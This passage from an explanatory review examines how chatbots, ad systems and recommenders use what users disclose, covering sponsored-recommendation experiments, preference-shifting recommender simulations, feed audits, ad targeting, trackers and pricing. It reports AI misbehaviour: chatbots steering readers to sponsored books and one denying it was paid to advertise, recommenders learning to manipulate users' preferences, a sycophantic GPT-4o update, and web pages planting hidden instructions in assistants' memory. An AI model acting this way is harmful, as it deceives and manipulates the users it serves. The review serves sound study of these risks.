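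The experiment therefore provides little evidence that readers were worse off. But its design made a large loss unlikely, because the sponsored book was chosen at random from five close matches and nobody spent their own money. A real sponsor would presumably pay to promote whatever earns it the most, as with the sponsored flights that cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. The researchers also asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, which made the chatbot's claims harder to check. They did not find out later whether anyone enjoyed their book.

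### Experiments with "Sponsored" labels

With the label and advance warning, 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them. This 5.7-point difference could be chance, but the margin of error also allows for a true reduction of 15 points. The researchers recruited the labelled group about two weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable than if they had recruited both together.

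Most people in the labelled group said they had noticed no bias, even though they had been warned that the chatbot would promote some books. Salvi and his co-authors suspect that readers saw the labels but did not take them into account when judging the chatbot's advice. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because it asked about "bias", and readers might not use that word for promotion that the chatbot had announced.

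When readers noticed bias, they were usually right about its direction. Under active persuasion, about 80% of the books they flagged were sponsored. The identification scores in the table are low mainly because readers who noticed nothing scored zero.

A label may also have little effect because it marks only the sponsored book, while much of the persuasion seems to have come from faint praise of the other books and warnings about them. The chatbots also promoted sponsored books in much the same way with or without a label, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

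People may also overlook a label. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, asked 179 people to use a chatbot for a few short tasks, such as reviewing a film, planning meals and writing a cover letter. One group's chatbot had no advertising, while the other two groups' chatbots worked product recommendations into their answers. One of these two groups also saw a small "Sponsored" link under each answer that contained an advertisement. About half of that group did not notice the link, and only four people clicked it.

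More people, about 18, asked the chatbot about the advertising or told it to stop. This didn't always help. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

Labels did affect how people judged the chatbot. With GPT-4o, participants rated answers with hidden advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements, and some mistook the advertisers' links for references. They gave lower ratings when the advertisements were labelled. Tang and colleagues did not measure whether the labels changed what anyone bought, so the book experiment is the better evidence on choices. Its results resemble those for political advertisements, where pop-up warnings about targeting didn't remove the advantage of matching an advertisement to the reader's personality.

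### How much tailored advertising depends on personal information

Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that inferred each user's demographics, interests and personality from the conversation and stored them in a profile. It then matched the user's request to one of 576 topics, drew a product at random from about ten on that topic, and used the profile to adapt the advertisement.

The experiment can't show how much the profile added, because no group saw advertisements that ignored it. Most of the effect may have come from the topic of the request. For example, someone who asks for a diet plan is a good target for a calorie-counting app even if the chatbot knows nothing else about them.

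The evidence that the advertisements changed behaviour is also limited. In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses*, an article for general readers, Tang and Shin (2026) write that the advertisements influenced people's choices about products. But the evidence in the original paper is mostly self-reported, and only seven people clicked any link in the chatbot's answers.

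Users would have suffered some of the harm whatever they disclosed. When Tang and colleagues tested the advertising chatbot without profiles, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 64.6% to 62.2%, and its score on a programming test fell from 30.8% to 28.2%. Four other tests showed little change. One participant wanted a cover letter for a teaching job and got one that praised the design tool Canva. The advertisement made the letter less suitable, but a chatbot could add one like it to anyone's cover letter.

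Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, tested tailored and general advertisements separately. In the first experiment, 400 people compared AI and human-expert versions of advertisements written for people high in openness or neuroticism. When the advertisement matched the reader's personality, people preferred the AI's version 51.1% of the time and the expert's 48.9%, a difference that could be chance. In the second experiment, 800 people compared advertisements based on general techniques, such as appeals to authority or to what other people do, and preferred the AI's version 59.1% of the time.

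These figures don't show whether general persuasion works better than tailoring, because both experiments compared AI with human writers and neither compared a tailored advertisement with an untailored one. AI's smaller lead in tailored advertising could be explained by human experts also being good at it. The results show that AI can outdo human advertisers without any information about the reader. Meguellati and colleagues cite four studies by Matz and colleagues in which messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles worked better than messages without personalisation.

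The three main experiments therefore provide only one rough estimate of what personal information adds, and it is based on a correlation. In the book experiment, active persuasion exceeded chat placement by 34 points, and by this estimate personal information accounted for about 8 of them.

*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) compared tailored and untailored advertisements in a field experiment. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote advertisements for four demographic groups, and the advertisements ran on Meta's platforms. The tailored versions did not significantly increase engagement, and some forms of tailoring reduced it for some groups. The advertisements that people called appealing in surveys did not always do well in practice, which is a reason for caution about experiments that rely on stated preferences.

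The models in this test were given only the broad group they were writing for, which is much less information than a shopper gives an assistant by describing their tastes. But tailoring the advertisements led Meta's software to show them to the intended group up to 8% more, even though the researchers had not told it to target that group.

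## Simulations, audits and field experiments on recommender systems

People also reveal their tastes by clicking, watching and scrolling. A recommender system uses this behaviour, together with any stated preferences, to rank posts, videos or products for each user. Withholding preferences is harder here than with a chatbot, because even pausing over a post gives the system information. But some platforms also offer a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows and ignores the user's clicks. Researchers can use this feed as an approximate baseline for disclosing no preferences.

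### How a feed can gain by changing its users

Many feeds rank items by how likely the user is to respond to them. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes, while TikTok's reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Such a system shows the items with the highest predicted engagement, then uses what the user does to adjust its later predictions.

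A system that maximises only the next click does not account for what the user will want later. Developers can instead use reinforcement learning to train a system to maximise engagement over a long period. Such a system can increase engagement by learning what the user wants, or by changing the user so that they click more readily.

Suppose a feed shows a reader 30 political articles, one at a time. The reader leans left and clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Each right-wing article annoys the reader, which adds 5 percentage points to their chance of clicking on left-wing articles from then on, up to a limit of 75%. A system that maximises the chance of a click on the next article shows only left-wing articles and gets 12 clicks on average. A system that maximises total clicks starts with seven right-wing articles, which raise the reader's chance of clicking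 on left-wing ones to 75%, then shows 23 left-wing articles and gets about 18 clicks on average.

The reader's preferences have become more partisan. Whether the reader is worse off depends on whether we judge by their original preferences or their new ones. The last column of the table uses their original click rates to measure how much they wanted each article.

| What the feed shows | Average clicks | Value by original tastes |
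|---|---|---|
| Left-wing articles only | 12 | 12 |
| Seven right-wing articles, then 23 left-wing | about 18 | 9.9 |
| Left-wing and right-wing articles alternately | about 11.5 | 7.5 |

Judged by their original tastes, the reader loses 2.1 points compared with a system that simply served those tastes. But a system that knew nothing about the reader might alternate between the two sides, which would be worth only 7.5, so the reader is manipulated but still does better than at the silent baseline. If the alternative were a chronological feed with four left-wing articles in every five, it would be worth 10.2, and the case would be a no-show failure.

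### Simulations from 2020 to 2022

Three groups of researchers tested whether learning systems would find strategies like this, using simulated users whose interests could change in response to recommendations. The results therefore show what a system may learn if recommendations can change people's interests, but they don't measure how easily real people's interests change.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested two versions of a news recommender, scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. One version was a small neural network that learned only from its latest predictions. The other used population-based training, which ran 20 recommenders at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Putting an article at the top of the page increased users' interest in its topic, and users with little interest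 in the top article came back less often.

Population-based training improved accuracy faster than the plain version, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The mix of people using the service changed faster too, and after a few hundred steps a single type of user usually dominated. Both versions used the same scoring rule. The difference probably arose because copying the best performers favoured recommenders whose earlier choices had left them with more predictable users. Population-based training caused more change only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, and below that level it caused less.

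Krueger and his co-authors isolated the problem in a simple game. An agent that cooperated lost half a point immediately but gained a full point on the next turn. They set the agents to maximise only their immediate score, so the agents should never have cooperated. Plain learning algorithms behaved as intended, but agents with population-based training often learned to cooperate. Q-learning agents, also set to ignore future points, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. A developer therefore can't be sure that a system will be short-sighted just because it was set to maximise immediate reward.

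The researchers tried to fix this by rotating the agents between copies of the environment, so that if one agent changed its environment, another agent would get the benefit. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the recommender simulation.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, had a system recommend 30 articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources and gave it one point per click. Their "strong left" user resembled the reader in the example above. With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it mainly recommended right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them, and in the second half it returned to left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It used neither approach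 with centrists, whom its articles couldn't polarise.

The system needed a user's early clicks to identify which articles would polarise them, so disclosure made the targeting possible. A simple alternative got a similar number of clicks by recommending articles at random for the first third of the session and then sticking to whichever source had done best. Even so, the system learned the manipulative strategy each time the researchers repeated the training.

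Kasirzadeh and Evans discussed scoring recommendations against a model of the user's preferences instead of the user's actual clicks. They saw a problem with this, because someone who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting recommendations based on their old interests. They didn't test a penalty for changing users.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested a penalty for shifting users' preferences in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The simulated users drifted towards preferences that these users expected the feed to satisfy, and some preferences made users more predictable and so easier to engage. The researchers scored each recommender by the user's current preferences, by their original preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations, which served as a stand-in for natural change.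 The recommenders with a penalty learned to maximise the sum of all three scores, while the others maximised only the first.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By original preferences | By preferences formed under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-run, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-run, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
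| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but its recommendations had no value when judged by users' original preferences. Adding the penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and raised the recommender's score on those original preferences to 6.21. The short-run recommender also shifted preferences, but less.

These scores rely on knowing exactly what users want, which a real platform can't observe. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a model to infer preferences from past choices. It ranked the long-run recommenders correctly but overrated the one without a penalty, scoring it at 1.28 by original preferences instead of −0.08. The penalty can also hurt users by discouraging changes they would welcome, such as a new hobby. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which a long-run system would gain by shifting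 preferences, which may not be true of every real feed.

These experiments used small systems, but Williams and colleagues later found similar targeting in a chatbot trained on user feedback.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users to compare a real feed with what its users said they wanted. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated each tweet by saying whether they wanted to see others like it.

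Readers rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's political tweets expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. The algorithm also showed more tweets hostile to readers' political opponents, and its tweets left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so engagement was a poor guide to what people said they wanted from political tweets.

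Judged by users' stated wishes, a feed based on behaviour did a little better than a chronological one in general but worse on politics. This doesn't show that people's own clicks caused the worse result on politics, because an angry tweet that engages almost everyone would presumably also rank highly for a user with no history. Testing this would require running the same algorithm with and without each person's history.

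The researchers also built a third feed by re-ranking the same twenty or so tweets according to participants' answers. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and fewer that were hostile to the reader's own side. It showed about as much hostility towards opponents as the algorithm's feed did. A feed that follows stated preferences may therefore satisfy people while showing them fewer opposing views. Because there were so few tweets to re-rank, and half of them had been selected for engagement, it is hard to know whether a full-scale version would do the same.

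Twitter's algorithm did not have the survey answers, so it ignored these stated preferences and could not have exploited them. A system exploits a preference when it uses it to pick something worse for the user. If the system ignores the preference, the user is no worse off than if they had kept it to themselves. The user may see the same unwanted posts in either case, so an audit has to compare people whose preferences reach the system with people whose don't.

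### YouTube's feedback buttons

Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* compared sending YouTube feedback with sending none, using a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. For volunteers in four randomly assigned groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of the platform's own feedback signals, while for a control group it sent nothing. The control group expressed the same kind of preference without YouTube receiving it, which makes the group an unusually good baseline for measuring the effect of sending feedback.

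The researchers then checked how often YouTube recommended videos similar to those a volunteer had rejected. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the share of these unwanted recommendations that each signal prevented, among pairs of videos that researchers had picked out as likely to be similar:

| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
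| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

On average, every signal reduced unwanted recommendations, but none prevented even half of them. YouTube seems to have given these preferences too little weight rather than used them against people. One participant suspected that negative feedback led to more bad recommendations, and the averages could hide a minority whose recommendations did get worse.

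The results also depend on what counts as unwanted. A video can resemble a rejected one and still be welcome. Volunteers may also have kept watching videos similar to those they rejected, which would have sent YouTube the opposite signal. Even without feedback, only about 2.3% of later recommendations in the control group were too similar to a rejected video.

Many people never use such controls. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, surveyed 300 adult American YouTube users and found that 44% didn't know the "Not interested" button existed. Convenience also affects how often people give feedback. Mozilla's volunteers gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos when they had the extra button and 37 times without it. A few people gave far more feedback than the rest, so that difference could be due to chance, but a similar gap among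 the other volunteers was statistically reliable.

### Field experiments on feeds and opinions

Several large experiments have found that changing a feed has little effect on political hostility or polarisation. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on how people felt about the opposing political camp between two weeks and three months after it began. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes two related experiments, one that reduced posts from politically like-minded sources and one that reduced reshared posts. Neither made people's opinions less polarised.

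These experiments mostly took something away from people who had already used the feeds, perhaps for years. If an algorithm had changed their views earlier, switching it off might not reverse the change. On X, formerly Twitter, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. According to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023.

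*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that switching the algorithm on made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching it off had no comparable effect, and neither change affected users' party identification or their hostility towards the other side.

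Lasting changes in what people followed help explain this asymmetry. According to Nature Asia's summary of the findings, the algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and political activists and fewer from traditional news outlets. People who switched to it were more likely to follow conservative activists, and the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, says they kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. A user who tries the algorithmic feed and then returns to the chronological one therefore doesn't see the same feed as before.

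The experiment is good evidence that a feed can shift opinions, but weaker evidence that disclosing preferences harms anyone. Opinions shifted in one direction on average, possibly because the algorithm promoted the same kinds of posts to most people, whatever they had clicked on. The results also don't show that people who changed their minds were worse off by their own preferences.

Measuring individual opinions may miss some effects. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) acknowledges that the X experiment found no effect on hostility, but its analysis suggests that a chronological feed makes the debate as a whole less segregated.

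Other experiments have changed feeds without a platform's help. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), 9,386 people installed a browser extension that altered their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds. The study tested five ways of ranking posts, four meant to reduce polarisation and one meant to increase knowledge of the news. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), researchers used quizzes with rewards to encourage young American adults to follow five video creators during the 2024 election campaign. Following progressive-minded creators moved people's policy views to the left. Within each treatment group, an algorithm picked the creators who best matched each person's interests, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the videos from the effect of the matching.

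### Evidence that would establish manipulation

Ranking posts by engagement can change people's opinions as a side effect. In the simulations, this counts as manipulation only if the system chooses its recommendations because they change people. Kasirzadeh and Evans define this with a thought experiment in which the same system is trained in a world where recommendations don't affect what users want later. If it would then make different recommendations, the real system is exploiting its influence over users.

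Researchers can run this test in a simulation by turning the influence off. They can't do so with real people, but a company could come close by training two versions of its recommender, one for long-run engagement and one for immediate responses only, and assigning users to them at random. Evidence of manipulation would have several parts:

- The long-run version changes what people want more than the short-run version does.
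- The change makes those people more engaged later.
- The system accepts lower engagement at first to bring the change about, as when it showed right-wing articles to left-wing users.

The experiment on X provides only part of this evidence. Users' views changed and their engagement rose, but nobody has shown that the algorithm promoted conservative posts because doing so would make users more engaged later.

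To establish a no-show failure as well, the company would need a third group whose feed used the same long-run system without access to their own history. It would also have to ask people, before the experiment began, what they wanted, because people whose preferences have shifted may approve of the result. Outside researchers can't easily run this test because they would need to control both the training and the data.

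### Users who withhold or distort signals

Some people already manage what feeds learn about them. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) cites a large experiment by Cen and colleagues in which people used their own theories of how an algorithm works to shape what it would recommend. A model by Haupt and colleagues predicts that such users will exaggerate whatever distinguishes them from people with other tastes. For instance, a jazz fan who also enjoys pop might skip every pop song to avoid being mistaken for a typical listener, and a feed that rewards this isn't strategyproof.

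Managing a feed is harder for people who act on impulse. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who decides deliberately whether to start an item but impulsively how long to continue. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but also loves a distracting singer. When the singer comes on, the person listens for a long time, and the system counts this as success.

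Suppose a calm song is worth 10 to this listener and one by the singer is worth 8, and that the system plays the singer by default because most people prefer it. In the simplest case, refusing the singer once is enough to identify the listener as someone who wants calm music. Refusing costs 8 points now and brings 10 points at every later step instead of 8. If the listener discounts each step into the future by a factor $\gamma$, refusing is worthwhile when

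$$\frac{10\gamma}{1-\gamma} > \frac{8}{1-\gamma}, \quad \text{so} \quad \gamma > 0.8$$

Shirali converts this into a planning horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the listener has to look more than five steps ahead. If the singer's songs were worth 9, the horizon would be ten steps. The closer the tempting option is in value to the better one, the further ahead the listener has to look for correcting the system to be worthwhile.

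A listener with a shorter horizon keeps accepting the singer and misses the benefit that a clearer signal would have brought. This isn't a no-show failure, because the system would also have played the singer to someone it knew nothing about.

A button for showing disinterest can help even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Suppose the listener loses 1 point by pressing it, and the singer holds their attention twice as long as calm music does. They can press the button and still play the singer almost half the time, so they give up less while the system learns. The required horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5. In the model, the system responds to the button, but Mozilla's results suggest that this is optimistic.

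People also try to change what others see. In a survey by Fedorova and colleagues, 32 of 100 users of recommendation platforms said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. Some campaigns ask people to do this for creators whose work they believe an algorithm is suppressing.

Fedorova and colleagues model why this can work. Many recommenders predict missing ratings from patterns that users share, and keep only the strongest patterns. In a small example based on this idea, four readers each give a popular book 5 points, two others each give a niche book 5 points, and everyone gives the other book 0. Here, the strength of a pattern (its singular value) is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings, which is 10 for the popular book and about 7.1 for the niche one. If the system drops every pattern weaker than 7.5, it discards the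 two niche readers' honest ratings and recommends the popular book to all six readers.

If one of the four mainstream readers gives the niche book 4 points instead of 0, the strength of the weaker pattern rises to just over 7.5, so the system keeps that pattern and recommends the niche book to the two readers who want it. The mainstream reader still gets the popular book, having given it 5 points. But if readers who help in this way exaggerate too much, the system may misclassify them as niche readers.

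Fedorova and colleagues also simulated such a campaign with records from the book site Goodreads. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, then trained it again on data in which 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books had added niche books to their shelves. Recommendations improved significantly for the readers the campaign was meant to help, with little effect on overall accuracy. In their theoretical model, a platform that maximises engagement also gains from the campaign, because the extra ratings count as engagement.

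## What deployed products do with what users tell them

In simulations and experiments, researchers can compare sharing a preference with withholding it because they control both conditions. For products on the market, most of the evidence comes from companies' own terms, official inquiries and outsiders who record what a product sends or displays. This evidence shows what companies do with personal information, but rarely what the same user would have got by withholding it. Someone who tells Meta's assistant about a hike may later see an advertisement for boots. Nobody outside Meta knows which advertisement would otherwise have appeared, or whether the user would have been better off with it.

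### How a chat leads to an advertisement in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 11 August it had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads appear below answers for adults on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription.

Suppose a user mentions a new baby in one chat and asks for quick dinner recipes in another a month later. What the user said can influence an advertisement in four steps:

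1. The recipe request gives the current chat a topic. OpenAI's own example is that someone researching recipes may see meal kits or grocery delivery.
2. ChatGPT may have kept the baby in its memory. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, distinguish memories the user asked a chatbot to save from those it infers from past chats.
3. ChatGPT also builds a list of interests. Search Engine Land describes a settings tab that stores preferences inferred from the user's reactions to earlier advertisements.
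4. OpenAI's software compares all this with the available advertisements and ranks them by factors that include relevance and how much each advertiser has bid.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page from October 2026, lists the settings that interrupt this process. If the user turns personalisation off, OpenAI selects advertisements using only the current chat and basic details such as general location, which is close to a silent baseline. A separate switch stops advertisements from drawing on past chats and memory, so a user can let ChatGPT use its memory of the baby to suggest recipes without letting OpenAI use it to select advertisements.

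Neither switch reduces what the user can do with ChatGPT, but free users who choose to remove the advertisements get fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation. Temporary chats also have no advertisements. By default they don't use stored memories, although InternetUA's *ChatGPT вас не забув* (2026) reports that some users can now let a temporary chat use them.

The rules are stricter in the European Union, where OpenAI's privacy policy requires consent before the company can use past chats to inform advertisements (Cornelißen, 2026, *ChatGPT-Werbung*). Without consent, OpenAI can still use the current chat, the user's location, the time of day and the type of device. In October, OpenAI's help page still listed personalised advertisements as unavailable in the European Economic Area.

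OpenAI reported in March that users rarely dismissed the advertisements, which had not affected its measures of consumer trust. Neither result shows whether people who bought something were glad they did. OpenAI could test the effect of users' disclosures by turning personalisation off for a random group and comparing what that group and other users bought, paid and returned.

### Sponsors, answers and targeting

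OpenAI states that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers, that the two run on separate systems, and that the chatbot can't see an advertisement unless the user shares it. If this is accurate, what users disclose can change the advertisement under an answer but not the answer itself. That would rule out the most effective technique in the book-shopping experiment, where a chatbot's sales talk swayed far more readers than placement did. Outsiders could partly check the claim by sending the same requests from accounts with and without advertisements.

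Advertisers don't receive chats or memories, but they can still choose whom to reach. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts, Phone Number* (Cox, 2026) describes how the news site 404 Media bought two ads to test the system. It entered a "context hint" describing people asking about privacy or current technology. OpenAI treats such hints as guidance for matching, not as strict rules. Advertisers can also upload email addresses or phone numbers, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT accounts. They can target a list only if at least 25,000 users match, which prevents them from singling out one person.

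A click could still reveal what a user was discussing. If a lender aims an advertisement at people discussing debt, anyone who arrives through it has probably been discussing debt, and the lender could offer that visitor different terms without seeing the chat. Cox didn't test for this, and hints are loose enough that some visitors would have been discussing something else.

OpenAI keeps advertisements away from sensitive topics, including health and politics. Meta's list of topics it doesn't use for advertising is longer, and also covers religion, sexual orientation, ethnic origin and trade union membership. Neither company names personal finances, the information that led agents in the flight tests to recommend more expensive tickets.

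### Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic

Google treats its chatbot and its search engine differently. In its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 26 October, Google states that chats in the Gemini app are not being used to show advertisements and promises clear notice of any change. This may change, as *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) reported on 5 December that a Google DeepMind job listing revealed plans for advertisements based on Gemini conversations.

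AI Mode, the chatbot in Google Search, already shows advertisements. Google had long promised not to use the content of Gmail, Drive or Photos to personalise advertisements. On 16 October 2026 it added an exception for users who make that content available to other Google services that support personalised advertising. *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) shows the old and new wording side by side. The exception applies to users who connect their inbox to AI Mode through an optional feature called Personal Intelligence.

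Slashdot's *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search Could Be* (2026) quotes an example from the news site Digital Trends. A traveller asks Google's AI Mode where to eat near their hotel. It finds the hotel in a Gmail booking confirmation and suggests restaurants nearby. Google chooses ads to fit the question and the answer, so the email influences the ads even though no advertiser sees it.

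This traveller is probably better off for connecting the inbox, because AI Mode couldn't have found the hotel without it. They would be worse off if the email also showed that the hotel was expensive and AI Mode then promoted restaurants that cost more than they wanted to spend. No published test of AI Mode appears to have compared the two situations. Users can disconnect their apps, but Sood (2026) warns in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* that data Google has already saved may remain in their search history.

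Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its AI to select advertisements and posts in most regions. In its announcement, Meta (2025) gives the example of a user who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots. A remark to the chatbot can therefore affect what another app recommends. Users can adjust their advertising preferences, and they can stop their AI chats on WhatsApp from affecting their other accounts by keeping WhatsApp out of Meta's shared Accounts Center. The announcement lists no setting that excludes AI chats altogether.

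It has also become harder to find out how Meta makes these choices. In *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, Naidu (2025) compared versions of Facebook's privacy policy and found that the December 2025 version no longer explains which information determines the ads a person sees.

Microsoft put advertisements in its chatbot, now called Copilot, earlier than its rivals. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024) describes a planned feature that would draw on the whole session, not just the latest request. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its chatbot Claude would stay free of advertising and that advertisers would not influence its answers.

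### What chatbots send to other companies

A company can keep its promises about advertisements and still pass on information through trackers, small pieces of other companies' software that measure how people use a website. Jazlan and colleagues sent the request "pregnancy test near me" to 20 chatbots and recorded the network traffic. Seventeen shared information with at least one outside company, and fifteen shared the conversation's address or identifier. Three of the smaller services (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable text from both the request and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, which records sessions so that website owners can replay them.

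Some leaks came from ordinary design choices. Claude put words from the request in the page title, and a customer-support tool on the page sent that title to the tool's provider. Some services also sent scrambled versions of users' email addresses. The same address always produces the same scrambled version, so a company that already has the address can recognise the person. Private chat modes reduced tracking substantially.

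In May 2026, IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, tested nine AI assistants in Spain with health questions. Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, reports that six of the nine assistants' websites sent outside companies material such as conversation links, automatically generated chat titles, prompts or screenshots. Rejecting cookies left 80.8% of the outside services active.

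The two studies seem to disagree about Gemini and Meta AI. Jazlan and colleagues found that neither contacted an outside company, while the IMDEA researchers found that all nine assistants contacted an advertising or tracking company. The findings probably differ because the IMDEA researchers counted Google's and Meta's own advertising and analytics services as outside companies.

*Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), another study of these leaks, cites class actions that accuse OpenAI and Perplexity of sending information from conversations to third parties through trackers. The traffic studies show that data left the chatbots, but not that any recipient used it to choose an advertisement or set a price. The harm they document is therefore a loss of privacy.

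### Individual prices

In July 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, ordered eight companies that help retailers set prices to explain how they use personal data. The eight included Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey. In January 2025 the agency's staff published initial findings based on documents from six of them. The six had at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothing shops. Their tools could draw on a shopper's location, demographics, browsing history, mouse movements and items left in an online basket.

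The staff illustrated the findings with invented examples because the companies' documents were confidential. In one, software identifies a shopper as a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of results. This is steering, because no price changes. The inquiry is strong evidence that retailers can buy such tools, but it doesn't establish how often retailers use them to charge individuals more, or what any shopper would have paid without a profile.

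The best-known recent test of prices looked at Instacart, an American grocery delivery service. Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, had 437 volunteers look up the same products from the same shops at the same time, and published the results in December 2025. About three-quarters of the products had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23% above the lowest. At one Safeway in Washington, shoppers saw five different prices for a dozen eggs, from $3.99 to $4.79.

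Instacart said that retailers were running random price tests that used no personal data. The volunteers' results fit this explanation. A shopper who saw the $4.79 price would have paid 80 cents more than one who saw the lowest price, but not necessarily because of anything that shopper had disclosed. If prices were assigned at random, someone with no purchase history was as likely to see the high price as anyone else. Instacart ended the tests later that month.

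Showing that personal data caused a price difference requires a different kind of test. Researchers could create pairs of accounts that differ in one respect, such as a history of buying expensive brands, and compare their prices at the same moment. They would need many pairs, since random price tests produce differences even between identical accounts. Retailers could still use the results of random tests to personalize prices later. A retailer that knows which shoppers bought the eggs at $4.79 can look for what they have in common and use it to estimate how much other people would pay.

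AI can also set prices without personalizing them. In July 2025, Delta Air Lines told investors it planned to have AI help set a fifth of its domestic fares by the end of the year. After senators asked whether this meant charging each traveller the most they would pay, the airline replied that it did not set individual prices using personal data and had no plans to. An AI system can change a fare every hour in response to demand and still offer everyone the same fare at any moment.

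### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Users shared examples of it praising bad ideas and endorsing risky decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Results from automated evaluations and small trials with real users had looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released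 the update.

This is the closest known case of users' honest feedback making a shared model worse for them. It isn't proof, because OpenAI didn't report training the same update without the ratings. Users who had never rated anything got the same model, so the loss didn't depend on whether a particular user had given feedback.

OpenAI wrote that user memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later tests of user profiles are compatible with this, but OpenAI gave no figures comparing users with and without memory.

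Other companies can also try to alter what an assistant stores. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that, when clicked, opened the user's assistant with a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. They found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. They documented attempts but did not establish how many users later received a biased recommendation. The user did not disclose the planted memory, but it works because the assistant treats its stored notes as information about what the user wants.

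### What people tell chatbots and what they expect

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), published by OpenAI, used software to classify a large sample of messages by topic. Only 2.1% concerned products to buy and 1.9% concerned relationships or personal reflection, but users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so 1.9% comes to roughly 340 million a week. Counting topics also misses much of what people disclose. A request for help with a cover letter reveals the user's work history, and a request for recipes may reveal an illness.

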